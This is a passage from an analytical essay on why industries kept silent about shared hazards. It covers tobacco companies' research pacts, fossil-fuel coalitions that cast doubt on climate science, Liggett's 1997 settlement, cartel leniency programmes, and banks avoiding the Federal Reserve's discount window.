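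The companies also monitored one another. Wakeham's memo shows that Philip Morris followed its rivals' laboratory work. One set of guidelines proposed for the 1974 review committee would have had it reconsider outside projects funded by individual companies as well as joint ones. Harris's testimony also covers a 1983 dispute in the Netherlands between Philip Morris and British American Tobacco over Barclay cigarettes, and a 1977 apology from United States Tobacco.

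It makes sense that the companies broke their agreement on research more readily than they departed from their shared public position. The other companies could only guess that a secret study was happening, and it did them little harm unless its results came out. A public admission would have hurt them immediately, and everybody would have known who made it.

### The companies' explanation

The companies denied any conspiracy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2004) records Dan Webb, a lawyer for Philip Morris, challenging Farone about a related claim, that the companies had agreed not to advertise their cigarettes as safer than their rivals'. Webb offered two other reasons for the lack of such advertising. Federal Trade Commission guidelines restricted cigarette advertisements, and the companies feared that health claims would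 lead the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate them.

Farone agreed that he had discussed the second fear while at Philip Morris, but he didn't recall seeing it in any document about the gentleman's agreement and thought the two were separate. Webb then turned to Premier, a cigarette that heated tobacco instead of burning it. R.J. Reynolds had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it in the 1980s, by Webb's account, and had test-marketed it. Webb presented it as an example of what happens when a company tries to advertise health claims.

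Reynolds was prepared to spend a great deal of money on Premier. This is awkward both for those who think the companies had a firm pact not to compete on safety and for those who think fear of regulators stopped them all.

Webb's explanation works well for advertising, because a company acting alone might avoid health claims for those reasons. It works less well for research, because a company can study what its product does to people and publish the results without advertising a health claim. But each company's fear of lawsuits might have been enough to keep it from doing that research. That fear and the pact would have produced nearly the same behaviour. The main evidence for a pact, rather than fear alone, is that insiders talked about an agreement and noticed when others broke it.

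Farone wasn't a neutral witness, since he testified as an expert for the government and had helped the FDA. Washington Post Magazine's *Reengineering the Cig* (1999) quotes one official who called him "the diamond" among the industry's former insiders, though Philip Morris viewed him much less favorably. But his testimony on the central point fits a memo that Wakeham wrote decades earlier, and not for use in court.

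The companies probably had an understanding about research, but it was loose and some evaded it. They kept much more strictly to their common public position, which they maintained through organisations with offices, budgets and staff.

### Magazines that carried cigarette advertisements

The industry also influenced outsiders who needed its money. After cigarette advertising left American television and radio at the start of 1971, magazines became an important outlet for it. Kenneth Warner, Linda Goldenhar and Catherine McLaughlin tested whether this revenue discouraged magazines from writing about the danger in *Cigarette Advertising and Magazine Coverage of the Hazards of Smoking* (1992). For each of 25 years (1959–1969 and 1973–1986), they recorded which of 99 American magazines published an article on the risks of smoking.

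| Chance of covering the risks in a given year | Magazines without cigarette advertisements | Magazines with them |
|---|---|---|
| All magazines | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| Women's magazines | 11.7% | 5.0% |

At these rates, a typical women's magazine without cigarette advertisements would have covered the risks of smoking in about three of the 25 years, and one with them in just over one year. After Warner and colleagues adjusted for other influences on coverage, the evidence was much clearer for women's magazines than for magazines as a whole. They also found that magazines that got a larger share of their advertising revenue from cigarettes were less likely to cover the risks.

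The gap doesn't prove that advertising kept editors quiet. An editor who worried about smoking might have both refused the advertisements and commissioned the articles, in which case neither caused the other. A magazine for people interested in health would also have had more reason to write about smoking and less appeal to a cigarette company. The link with the share of revenue makes these explanations somewhat less likely, because a difference only between editors who accepted cigarette money and those who refused it wouldn't produce a gradient among those who accepted it. But editors who took only a little of the money might still have been more worried than those who took a lot.

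A better test would use the end of broadcast cigarette advertising, which sent more cigarette money to magazines for reasons unrelated to their editors. If the money discouraged coverage, the magazines that gained the most after 1971 should have covered smoking less than they had before.

Even if advertising caused the whole gap, it explains only part of the silence, because magazines that took no cigarette advertisements still ignored the subject in about seven years out of eight. Editors may have thought it was old news, or that readers who smoked did not want to read about it.

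### Scientists who took the industry's money

The industry funded some of the best research institutions in the United States. *Science*'s *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reported that Rockefeller University received $7.2 million between 1975 and 1988 from the company that became RJR Nabisco, Reynolds's parent, and $655,000 from Brown & Williamson between 1980 and 1991. The Salk Institute received $280,000 from Philip Morris between 1977 and 1995. Rockefeller's spokesperson called its grants "completely unrestricted".

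Some recipients saw nothing wrong with taking tobacco money. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* describes the view of Sato, a researcher who sat on the scientific advisory board of the Council for Tobacco Research. He liked to tell a story about a doctor with a machine in his basement that turned dirty money into clean money, and he argued that what mattered was how scientists used the money. Sato had a point, because a grant with no conditions can pay for good biology.

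None of this shows that Rockefeller or Salk scientists held back anything they would otherwise have said about smoking. The industry's influence on which research got done and who spoke for it is better documented. The Research Liaison Committee could turn down a lung cancer proposal and pay for a survey about annoyance without changing any scientist's mind. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* describes the industry's research committee as a source of "lucrative employment for scientists willing to cast doubt" on the evidence. When such scientists testified and nobody knew who had paid them, the public would have thought independent experts were more divided than they were.

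### What the executives knew

*DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes Kessler's finding 4034 that, over about fifty years, the companies had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents. They did so to maintain their public positions, protect themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation. She added that different companies did these things at different times.

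The tobacco companies' behavior was strategic silence, supported by open cooperation and probably by a tacit research pact. Sincere denial explains it poorly. Panzer described doubt as something the industry created, and the industry hid who was paying its witnesses, which people who trust their own evidence rarely need to do. The destruction of documents is not conclusive, since an executive who honestly doubted the science might still destroy papers that he thought a jury would misread. Pluralistic ignorance is no better an explanation, because the companies' executives, lawyers and scientists met constantly and discussed the problem in detail.

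The case that the companies were sincere is strongest for the early years. The historian Allan Brandt testified for the government that doctors around the world had agreed by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, but he acknowledged that "there was a group of skeptics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link*. The companies argued in their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the promises in the Frank Statement were not false when they made them and that they had kept them. An executive in January 1954 could perhaps have believed that the science would turn out well for cigarettes, but this would have been much harder to believe after the Surgeon General's report ten years later. But the promise to reveal research results didn't depend on how the science turned out, and the companies knew which of their own results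 they were withholding.

It is harder to say what any particular executive believed. The government sued companies and trade bodies, not individuals. As the D.C. Circuit explained, a company's intent to defraud depends on the state of mind of the employees who made, ordered or approved a statement, and courts usually have to infer this from circumstances. They may infer it when a company publicly denies what its own research repeatedly finds. This is a reasonable way to hold a company responsible, but some individuals may have known less than their colleagues or talked themselves out of what they knew.

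Philip Morris is responsible for some of the missing evidence. In 2004, according to the Justice Department, Kessler found that eleven of the company's executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" had violated her order to preserve documents. She fined the company $2.75 million and barred all eleven from testifying.

The tobacco industry may have deceived some of its own executives. When chief executives told Congress in April 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, they had spent their careers in companies that had lawyers vet research and closed laboratories with inconvenient findings. Their pay, their reputations and their colleagues' livelihoods depended on the answer, and Bénabou would expect people to deceive themselves under those conditions. Their private habits would be better evidence of their beliefs than their testimony, just as Wall Street managers'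 home purchases hint at what they thought of house prices. It would help to know how many tobacco executives smoked and what they told their children about smoking.

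## How industries denied climate risk through shared organisations

The big cigarette makers were few, sold the same product, and had names every smoker knew. Fossil fuels support many more businesses, including oil companies, coal mines, power stations, railways and car makers. From 1989 many of these businesses belonged to an organisation that questioned climate science on their behalf, so a company could pay to have the science questioned without doing so in its own name.

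Suppose sixty companies would each gain 2 if governments delayed limits on emissions, and publicly disputing the science would cause the delay but lose the speaker 60 in reputation. No company would do this alone, but if all sixty speak through a coalition and share the blame equally, each loses 1 and gains 2. The arrangement breaks down when the public learns who the members are and blames the famous ones most. A petrol brand that takes 5 of the blame will leave, but a coal company that few consumers have heard of will stay.

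### What the industries knew

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) summarises what researchers and journalists have found in company archives. The American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil trade association, knew by the 1950s that burning fossil fuels might warm the planet. The coal industry knew by the 1960s, and electric utilities, the French oil company Total, General Motors and Ford knew by the 1970s. Grist reported that in 1977 the utilities' research body published an article warning that burning fossil fuels would be "essentially unacceptable" if climate change became a major concern. These dates show when somebody in each industry wrote about the danger, which doesn't mean that chief executives believed it.

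Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999, left the fullest record. Supran and colleagues reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these documents and papers contained a total of 16 forecasts of global temperature, dated between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the forecasts, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

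The researchers compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, in most cases up to 2019. They counted a forecast as accurate if the gap between predicted and observed warming could be due to chance. Ten of the 16 passed, or 63 percent. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same projection. When the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed, or 83 percent. A second test allowed for scientists who might have misjudged future emissions but correctly judged how the climate would respond to them. On that test, 75 percent passed by either count.

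Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, which is 100 percent for a perfect forecast and zero for one that does no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's forecasts averaged 67 percent, and 18 academic and government forecasts averaged 69 percent. Exxon's scientists expected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the outside scientists expected 0.19°C.

A graph from a confidential 1982 briefing implies that 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air would cause 1.3°C more warming than 450. In 2015 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said "we do not really know" what difference the higher level would make, because "the models simply are not that good".

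ExxonMobil spokesman Todd Spitler replied that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are wrong and that the company's research had produced more than 150 papers, according to Fortune (2023). Scientific American reported the company's view that the findings show only that its scientists kept pace with the field. Michigan Public (2023) noted that the company replied before the paper came out and did not address its details.

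The company has a point about secrecy, since its scientists published five of the 12 documents that contained forecasts. The study also supports its claim to have kept pace, as it found the company's forecasts about as good as everyone else's. But neither fact explains what its executives told the public. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody understood the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions, although his own scientists had been making them for more than twenty years.

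It would be unfair to judge executives only by the accuracy of forecasts that nobody could check for decades. The uncertainty the scientists reported at the time is better evidence. It was about as large as in academic work, and too small to allow for the possibility that humans were causing no warming. Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against the companies, but anyone can repeat their calculations from the published documents.

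### The Global Climate Coalition

In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate about the dangers of global warming. The following June, the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, reconstructs its history from tax records, congressional testimony, memos and interviews. The coalition grew from 16 member organisations to 79 within two years. On average, electric utilities made up about 22 percent of the membership, as did coal, steel and rail together, while oil and gas made up 15 percent. In 1994 members paid between $2,500 and $10,000 a year. The coalition's recorded spending totalled only $8.3 million over its lifetime.

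The coalition mainly argued that the science was too uncertain, that cutting emissions would cost too much, and that rich countries shouldn't act unless developing ones did. Its executive director, Shlaes (1994), wrote in a letter to journalists that there was "no observational evidence" that human activity had contributed to rising temperatures. He put the cost of energy taxes at $900 per household and said that waiting for better information would do almost no environmental harm. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of the coalition's studies, later admitted that the studies had deliberately ignored the cost of doing nothing.

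The coalition also obscured its presence at UN climate talks. *The Global Climate Coalition* (Climate Investigations Center, 2019) reports that 45 delegates at the 1996 meeting in Geneva had ties to the coalition, but only 28 disclosed them. The others registered under the names of other business groups, so governments may have thought several independent organisations had reached the same view.

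### What its own scientists wrote in 1995

The coalition had a science committee staffed by its members. Lenny Bernstein of Mobil co-chaired it with Porter Womeldorff of Illinois Power, a utility that relied heavily on coal. By December 1995 Bernstein had written most of a draft guide to climate science for the committee. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* reproduces the draft, in which he wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions was "well established and cannot be denied". He also reviewed the theories of climate sceptics, including Richard Lindzen and Patrick Michaels, and found them unconvincing.

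Before publishing the guide, members removed the passages on what scientists agreed about and the five pages rebutting the sceptics. In a bulletin dated the same month as the draft, the coalition cited Lindzen and Michaels and suggested that the warming was probably natural.

Brulle says the draft showed that human-driven climate change was an established fact. That slightly overstates it, because Bernstein wrote about the *potential* impact of emissions. A scientist could have agreed with him and still doubted that the effect was large enough to detect yet, which is the point Shlaes disputed in his letter. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body, first announced a "discernible human influence" that same December. The coalition's promotion of theories that its own adviser had rejected is much harder to excuse. According to the Climate Investigations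 Center, it was still promoting them in 1999.

The draft also makes pluralistic ignorance an unlikely explanation. Oil companies, utilities and coal interests all had people on the committee, so they could read the same assessment and see that the others had read it too. The members edited out their scientists' conclusions together, rather than each firm suppressing them separately. The public learned of this only because the draft came out in lawsuits that car dealers later brought over state limits on vehicle emissions.

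In 1996 the coalition joined an attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC chapter on human influence. *Physics Today* reported that the coalition's nine-page analysis accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing" for revising an earlier draft of the chapter. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, defended the revisions, and governments endorsed the report in Geneva that July. One IPCC official later called the coalition's campaign totally ineffective.

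### BP leaves

BP left the coalition in October 1996. Companies should consider climate policy, it explained, "when the possibility cannot be discounted" that greenhouse gases change the climate, without waiting for proof. Eight more companies had left by 2000. Combining Brulle's membership figures with the Climate Investigations Center's list of departures shows which industries they came from:

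| Sector | Average share of members | Companies that left, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 22% | 1 |
| Coal, steel and rail | 22% | 0 |
| Oil and gas | 15% | 5 |
| Chemicals | 12% | 1 |
| Transport, including car makers | 12% | 2 |

Seven of the nine made petrol or cars, which people buy under a brand name. Shareholders proposed resolutions against membership, and the campaign group Ozone Action pressed companies to quit. A photograph in Grist shows activists dressed as devils protesting against Shell's membership at its shareholder meeting in May 1997. The coalition's documents show that members worried about bad publicity after BP left. This fits the idea that a joint body protects its members only while few people notice who belongs to it.

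Oil companies could also expand into natural gas, which emits less carbon dioxide than coal for the same energy, while coal companies had no similar option. Some members left the coalition because they thought they had won. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. That December, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted developing countries. Many firms assumed the Senate would never ratify it and turned their attention elsewhere, a coalition official told Brulle. Companies that left for this reason had not changed their views on climate change.

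The oil companies also lost less influence by leaving than it seemed, because the American Petroleum Institute had represented them in the coalition from the start. In March 2000 the coalition restricted its membership to trade associations. President George W. Bush withdrew from Kyoto a year later. In June 2001 White House staff met the coalition with talking points that listed its advice as part of the reason. The coalition announced in January 2002 that it had disbanded.

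### Who held the network together

The coalition was one of at least twelve that opposed climate policy in the United States between 1989 and 2015. In an earlier study, Brulle treated two organisations as linked if they belonged to the same coalition. Drexel University's *Exposing the Networks of Climate Action Opposition, It’s Not Just Oil…* (2019) reports that the twelve coalitions had over 2,000 members, only 179 of which belonged to more than one. Coal companies, railways and utilities were the most numerous and influential of these.

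Brulle measured which organisations were central but did not test whether their position changed what anybody believed. The timing of the coalitions' activity is more informative. According to Roberts (2019), in *Brown Climate and Development Lab brings new wave of climate change countermovement*, they mobilised around the Kyoto treaty in 1997 and again when climate bills gained support, and many disbanded after Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010. This is some evidence that sincere doubt about the science did not drive them, since such doubt should not depend on what Congress was doing, but sincere doubters would also have had more reason to spend money when a costly law looked likely.

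In *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, Farrell (2015) identified 4,556 individuals and 164 organisations that promoted doubt about climate change, and linked two organisations if they shared a person, such as a board member. He measured an organisation's centrality by how often it lay on the shortest path between two others. Organisations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the foundations of the Koch family, who own a large energy and chemicals business, were significantly more central. The amount of money made no measurable difference.

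Farrell also used software to compare 40,785 documents from these organisations with climate coverage in three newspapers. Organisations with corporate funding wrote texts that resembled the coverage more closely, even after he adjusted for the organisations' type, age and assets. He estimated that the gap between organisations with and without corporate funding was about as large as the general rise in resemblance over six to eight years.

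Farrell's results only partly support his conclusion that influence comes from being in the well-connected core. Once he accounted for funding, an organisation's centrality did not predict how closely its texts resembled the news. The funding may not have caused the resemblance either. He told The Christian Science Monitor that money goes to the central groups because they are "better organized and better connected", which would make their success partly the reason for the donations. The resemblance is also weak evidence that think tanks shaped what journalists wrote, because it can arise when think tanks adopt the newspapers' vocabulary.

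Personal ties seem to influence funding. *Where Ideology Meets Private Interest* (2024) finds that foundations gave larger and more frequent donations to groups in this movement when the two were linked through their boards. But *Across the boards*, a study of US public companies, finds that climate-friendly practices spread between firms that share directors. So shared directors don't necessarily make firms quieter about a hazard, and what they spread probably depends on what the firms at the centre of the network want.

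### From denial to general acknowledgement

By the 2000s, flatly denying climate change had become difficult for a large company. Electric utilities left the clearest record of what replaced denial. *The American electric utility industry's role in promoting climate denial, doubt, and delay* (Williams et al., 2022) classified 188 documents that utilities, their trade associations and their front groups published between 1968 and 2019. Before 1980, the utilities' messages generally matched the science. In the 1990s, utility organisations founded and funded groups whose stated aim was to "reposition global warming as theory, not fact". They closed most of these groups after 2000.

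The 2035 Initiative's *Electric utilities misled the public on climate change for decades* gives the average year of each type of document:

| Message | Average year |
|---|---|
| Doubt | 1989 |
| Denial | 1996 |
| Delay | 2005 |
| Acknowledgement | 2006 |

The utilities began arguing for delay at about the same time as they accepted that the climate was changing. They said that other countries and industries were more responsible and that carbon capture or "clean coal" would solve the problem. Averages can hide large differences between documents, and some early ones also acknowledged the danger, but the message clearly changed after 2000.

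Cohen would call this implicatory denial, because the utilities accepted the facts but not the implications for themselves. Some of their arguments were reasonable, since a single utility can't stop global warming and other sectors do emit a great deal. A company's investments show its sincerity better than its arguments do. Roberts reports that by 2019, ten utilities with a history of opposing climate policy had all published plans to cut emissions, many by 80 percent or more by 2050. All ten planned to burn less coal, but also to invest heavily in natural gas, and most relied on technologies not yet on the market.

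In 2013 ExxonMobil was still publicly questioning whether humans were the main cause of warming, but by 2023 Spitler was describing the company as "part of the solution to climate change". That acknowledges the problem only in general terms, because it leaves out what the company's own products contributed.

It also leaves out what climate policy could do to the company's value. Between 1982 and 2005, ExxonMobil scientists published five studies that together implied the world could emit between 251 billion and 716 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 to 2100 without warming by more than about 2°C. Recent estimates are between 442 billion and 651 billion tonnes. If governments enforced such a limit, energy companies might never be able to sell some of the oil and gas they own. Supran and colleagues know of no occasion when ExxonMobil warned investors about this. Its managers may have thought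 that governments would never enforce the limit, and so far governments have not.

### The lawsuits

Lawsuits give companies another reason to keep their acknowledgements general. Dozens of US cities, counties and states have sued oil companies for misleading the public or to recover the cost of climate damage. An executive's admission that the company's products caused a particular share of that damage would help the plaintiffs much more than a general statement that the climate is changing.

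*Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* mentions that in 2019 ExxonMobil won a trial in New York over claims that it had misled people about climate change. The verdict does not settle the historical question, because a company can mislead the public for years without breaking the particular law a prosecutor has chosen.

The most important case now is *Suncor v. Boulder*, in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want oil companies to pay for local climate damage. The *Fossil Fuel Front Group Field Guide* (August 2026), from Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes the companies, calls the case a bellwether and says the US Supreme Court is set to decide it. The main question is whether federal law bars such claims under state law. If the companies win, many similar suits will probably fail before anyone has to hand over documents.

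### The retreat of 2024–2026

In 2021 a group of banks set up the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. The banks were jointly admitting a hazard, but their alliance broke up faster than the Global Climate Coalition had. The six largest US banks left in December 2024 and January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Several large banks elsewhere followed, and in October 2025 the remaining members voted to shut it down.

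Official pressure to disclose weakened too. In March 2024 the SEC adopted rules that would have required companies to report their material climate risks and some larger companies to report their emissions. It put the rules on hold within weeks because of legal challenges, and a year later it voted to stop defending them in court.

Companies may have gone quiet again because they want to avoid the subject, because their lawyers are nervous, or because they have changed their minds. For the banks, the legal explanation fits the timing best. In November 2024 Texas and other Republican-led states sued three big investment managers, accusing them of conspiring through climate groups to reduce coal production. US antitrust law largely protects companies that lobby the government together, as the Global Climate Coalition's members did, but gives much less protection to rivals who agree on how to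 run their businesses. Companies could therefore oppose climate policy together at less legal risk than they would face by acting on climate change together.

But a bank worried only about antitrust law could leave the alliance and keep its own target. Wells Fargo dropped its target for financed emissions in February 2025, so antitrust concerns alone don't explain its decision. The bank may have wanted to avoid a political fight, or it may no longer have expected governments and customers to cut emissions fast enough for the target to be realistic. The second reason would be a sincere change of mind about policy, and it wouldn't require new doubt about the science.

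Business leaders show little sign of having become sceptical of climate science. In *Greens in the boardroom*, Lerner and Osgood (2025) used directors' donations to environmentally minded politicians to estimate their personal views, and found that US company boards have become greener over time. Donations are a rough measure, because people give to politicians for many reasons. A director's views also needn't decide what a company announces.

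Some companies may also be doing as much on climate as before but talking about it less, which campaigners call "greenhushing". Their emissions and investment are better evidence of this than their press releases. A company that is silent mainly out of caution should keep up its spending on cleaner energy while announcing less, then resume its announcements once the legal and political threats fade. If the company has changed its mind, its spending should fall too.

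## What has ended collective silence

Telling people what others privately think can end a silence that rests on a misunderstanding. Banks, cigarette makers and oil companies mostly had a harder problem, because whoever spoke first expected to lose. They began to speak when something changed that expectation. In the tobacco industry, a company with little to lose broke ranks. Banks tried acting together, and governments later made them all disclose at once. Nuclear operators, who feared one another's accidents, sent inspectors into one another's plants.

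### Liggett breaks ranks

Liggett was the smallest of the five leading American cigarette makers. Its parent company was Brooke Group, whose chief executive and main owner, Bennett LeBow, had bought Liggett in 1986 mostly with borrowed money. Dahiya and Yermack (1999), in *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy*, compare its finances with those of its rivals:

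| In 1995 | Brooke Group | Philip Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the US cigarette market | 2% | 43% |
| Earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, as a share of sales | 4% | 23% |
| Long-term debt as a share of total capital | 72% | 15% |
| Largest shareholder's stake | 56.5% (LeBow) | 6.1% |

The industry's silence protected its profits, but Liggett had little profit to protect. If a gamble failed, Brooke's lenders would bear most of the loss, while LeBow would keep more than half of any gain.

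LeBow first gambled on a takeover of RJR-Nabisco, which sold both cigarettes and food. Its shares were cheap because investors feared that smokers' lawsuits would one day consume the food business's assets. LeBow and another investor, Carl Icahn, wanted to split off the food business and merge RJR's cigarette business with Liggett. On 13 March 1996 LeBow settled a nationwide class action for up to 5 percent of Liggett's pre-tax profits over 25 years. Two days later he settled with five states that were suing for the cost of treating smokers, and promised to help them against the other companies. The terms would have covered RJR too if the two firms had merged. RJR's shareholders disliked the plan, and LeBow gave up the takeover in April.

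Liggett settled again on 20 March 1997, with about twenty more states. It admitted that smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry marketed to minors. It also agreed to hand over its documents and let its staff testify. In her statement that day, the Washington State Attorney General (1997) said the deal would help to break an "insidious code of silence".

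The deal cost Liggett little. It paid $25 million at once and promised up to 25 percent of its pre-tax profits for 25 years. According to Frontline's *1997*, the company had made a pre-tax loss the year before, so a quarter of that year's profits would have been zero.

LeBow doesn't seem to have settled because he changed his mind about smoking. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* reported that his rivals released his sworn testimony from 1993, in which he said he did not believe tobacco was addictive and did not know whether smoking caused lung cancer. LeBow described the settlement as a way to escape "potentially bankrupting judgments". His admission was still useful to the states because its value depended on what Liggett could prove about the other companies.

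### Who gained and who followed

Dahiya and Yermack found that Brooke's shares beat the American stock market by 20 percent in the three days around the 1997 settlement, a gain of about $16 million. The three other listed tobacco companies lost about $12 billion relative to the market.

The rivals could therefore have paid LeBow a large sum to keep quiet and still come out ahead. Philip Morris had been paying part of Liggett's legal fees, so it knew that its weakest partner was struggling. Dahiya and Yermack find it puzzling that none of the others bought Liggett before LeBow broke ranks. Perhaps they assumed that nobody in the industry ever would.

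By November 1998 the states were ready to sign a settlement with the whole tobacco industry, but LeBow's earlier terms were so lenient that Liggett could have undercut the other companies. The states refused to go ahead until he gave up those terms. Philip Morris persuaded him to do so by paying $300 million for three small Liggett brands with a combined 0.18 percent of the market.

A dollar invested in Brooke shares in August 1995 was worth $4.35 by the end of September 1999. The same dollar would have been worth $2.28 in the S&P 500 index, $1.71 in Philip Morris, $1.28 in RJR and $1.22 in Loews, the owner of Lorillard.

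Dahiya and Yermack attribute much of the rivals' loss to LeBow, and the sharp falls in share prices on the days of his announcements support this. But the industry had other troubles. In 1992 the Supreme Court had allowed smokers to sue companies that concealed what they knew. In 1994 internal papers from Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, had become public, and in August 1996 a Florida jury that saw some of them awarded a smoker $750,000. Over the whole period from March 1997 to November 1998, the rivals' shares trailed the market by 20 percent, but chance could easily have produced a gap that size.

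The other companies soon followed LeBow into negotiations. Within two weeks of the first settlement, RJR's chief executive said he was interested in a resolution. In June 1997 the industry agreed to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years in return for limits on future lawsuits. Congress then tried to make the terms harsher, and the companies pulled out. The November 1998 settlement with 46 states cost them $206 billion over 25 years and left individual smokers free to sue.

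The other tobacco companies paid for the harm from smoking before they followed Liggett in admitting that they had caused it. Philip Morris said Liggett's confession "changes nothing", and waited until October 1999 to acknowledge on its website the medical consensus that smoking causes cancer.

### What the documents added

Liggett's documents mattered more than its acknowledgment that smoking causes cancer, which doctors already knew by 1997. After the 1992 ruling, a smoker's case could depend on whether a company had hidden what it knew. On the day of the settlement, four rivals obtained a court order in North Carolina to stop Liggett from releasing papers they considered confidential, including records of meetings between the companies' lawyers. The settlement already provided for such disputes by sending the contested papers to the courts hearing the tobacco cases, so that each judge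 could decide what the plaintiffs could see.

Most of what historians now know about the tobacco industry's silence comes from the larger companies' own files. Minnesota's settlement in May 1998 required the companies to open millions of pages to the public. The files showed that scientists, lawyers and executives had discussed the hazard among themselves for decades while the industry called it unproven. These memos are better evidence than a self-serving confession like LeBow's, because the companies did not write them to please a prosecutor.

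### Rewards for the first to confess

LeBow had to negotiate his discount, but competition authorities offer one in advance to members of price-fixing cartels. Under the US Justice Department's leniency policy, which it strengthened in 1993, the first company to report a cartel before an investigation starts automatically escapes prosecution, and so do managers who cooperate. A company that comes second can still expect a fine. Applications rose from about one a year before 1993 to more than one a month within a few years. In 1999 the French firm Rhône-Poulenc reported a worldwide vitamin cartel and paid no criminal fine, while its partners Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF paid $500 million and $225 million.

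Leniency for the first cartel member to confess works by making each member afraid that another will confess first. Suppose a company earns 15 a year from a cartel, will pay a fine of 100 if another member confesses, and will pay nothing if it confesses first. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that another member will confess this year, staying silent is worth 15 − 10 = 5. If it thinks the chance is 20 percent, and nothing else has changed, staying silent is worth 15 − 20 = −5 and it should confess at once.

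Leniency is harder to apply to a shared hazard than to price-fixing. A price-fixer confesses to a crime, and the state can promise not to prosecute. A company that keeps quiet about a danger for its own reasons may have committed no crime, and it may most fear lawsuits from people it has harmed, which a prosecutor can't waive. States could reward the tobacco company Liggett because they were the plaintiffs. Some people would also object that leniency lets a guilty party off. Michigan's attorney general answered this objection by describing Liggett as the least important culprit, who would testify against the worst ones.

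### Banks borrow together

No large bank in 2007 was in LeBow's position. A weak bank that spoke first could have lost its funding within days, and a strong one had little to gain. The Federal Reserve therefore tried to persuade banks to move together.

The Federal Reserve's discount window lends to banks against collateral so that a sound bank can survive when private lenders panic. A bank that borrows there admits that it needs cash. Until 2003, the Fed charged less than the market rate and made banks try everywhere else first, so anyone who learned of a loan could conclude that the borrower had run out of options. The Fed then raised the rate above the market's and stopped asking banks why they needed the money. Banks still avoided borrowing there because they feared that other lenders would see a loan as a sign of weakness. Economists call this discount window stigma.

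The Fed kept borrowers' names secret, but it published weekly lending totals for each of its regional banks, which let outsiders guess who was borrowing. Commercial bankers also sat on the regional banks' boards. According to a commentary on VoxEU, these directors could see who was borrowing, and the news may have reached competitors.

On 17 August 2007 the Fed halved the penalty on discount window loans, from 1 percentage point above its target rate to half a point, and began to offer loans of up to 30 days. Hardly any banks borrowed. Officials then approached a few of the largest ones (English and Mosser, 2018, *The Use and Effectiveness of Conventional Liquidity Tools*). The following week Citigroup, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wachovia each borrowed $500 million. In a joint statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Banks, Companies That Tapped Fed Reserve Rescue Programs*, they said they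 hoped to "encourage its use by other financial institutions". Wells Fargo declined to say whether it had borrowed and said it had "ample funds".

The gesture achieved almost nothing, though it cost the four banks very little. They said publicly that they had borrowed only as a demonstration, and they soon repaid most of the money. Suppose five banks out of a hundred are in trouble. If only those five borrow, anyone who learns of a loan knows the borrower is weak. If 45 sound banks also borrow, and nobody can tell the loans apart, the chance that any given borrower is weak falls to 10 percent. Because the four banks had told everyone which loans were for show, a struggling bank could not hide among them.

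Banks borrowed little from the discount window partly because of stigma, but also because many could borrow more cheaply, and for longer, from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders.

### Safety in numbers

In December 2007 the Fed created the Term Auction Facility, which lent to the same banks against the same collateral as its discount window, but by auction. Banks bid for 28-day loans, and all the winners paid the lowest successful bid. No bank could take more than a tenth of the money, so a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners. They received the money three days later, so a bid was not a sign that a bank needed cash that day.

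Ninety-three banks bid for over $60 billion in the first auction, on 17 December, and 31 of them shared the $20 billion on offer, at 4.65 percent. English and Mosser describe the thinking as "safety in numbers", because no bank had to wait for others to go first.

The auctions also let economists measure the stigma. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011) point out in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* that a bank that lost an auction could still borrow from the discount window, so it had no reason to bid above the window's rate unless it wanted to avoid the window. Between December 2007 and September 2008, more than half of the bidders exceeded that rate at least once, and about half of those did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered.

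On average, banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points extra in interest to avoid borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window, or about $340,000 on a 28-day loan of $1 billion. The premium rose to 1.26 points after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, so banks were willing to pay the most for secrecy when they most needed to borrow.

Armantier and colleagues found no sign that banks became less wary of the discount window after more of their peers had used it, though a bank that had recently borrowed there itself was less wary. The auctions changed the situation by letting many banks borrow on the same day for reasons outsiders couldn't tell apart. *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies* (2023) uses a formal model to explain how two programmes with the same borrowing requirements could carry different amounts of stigma.

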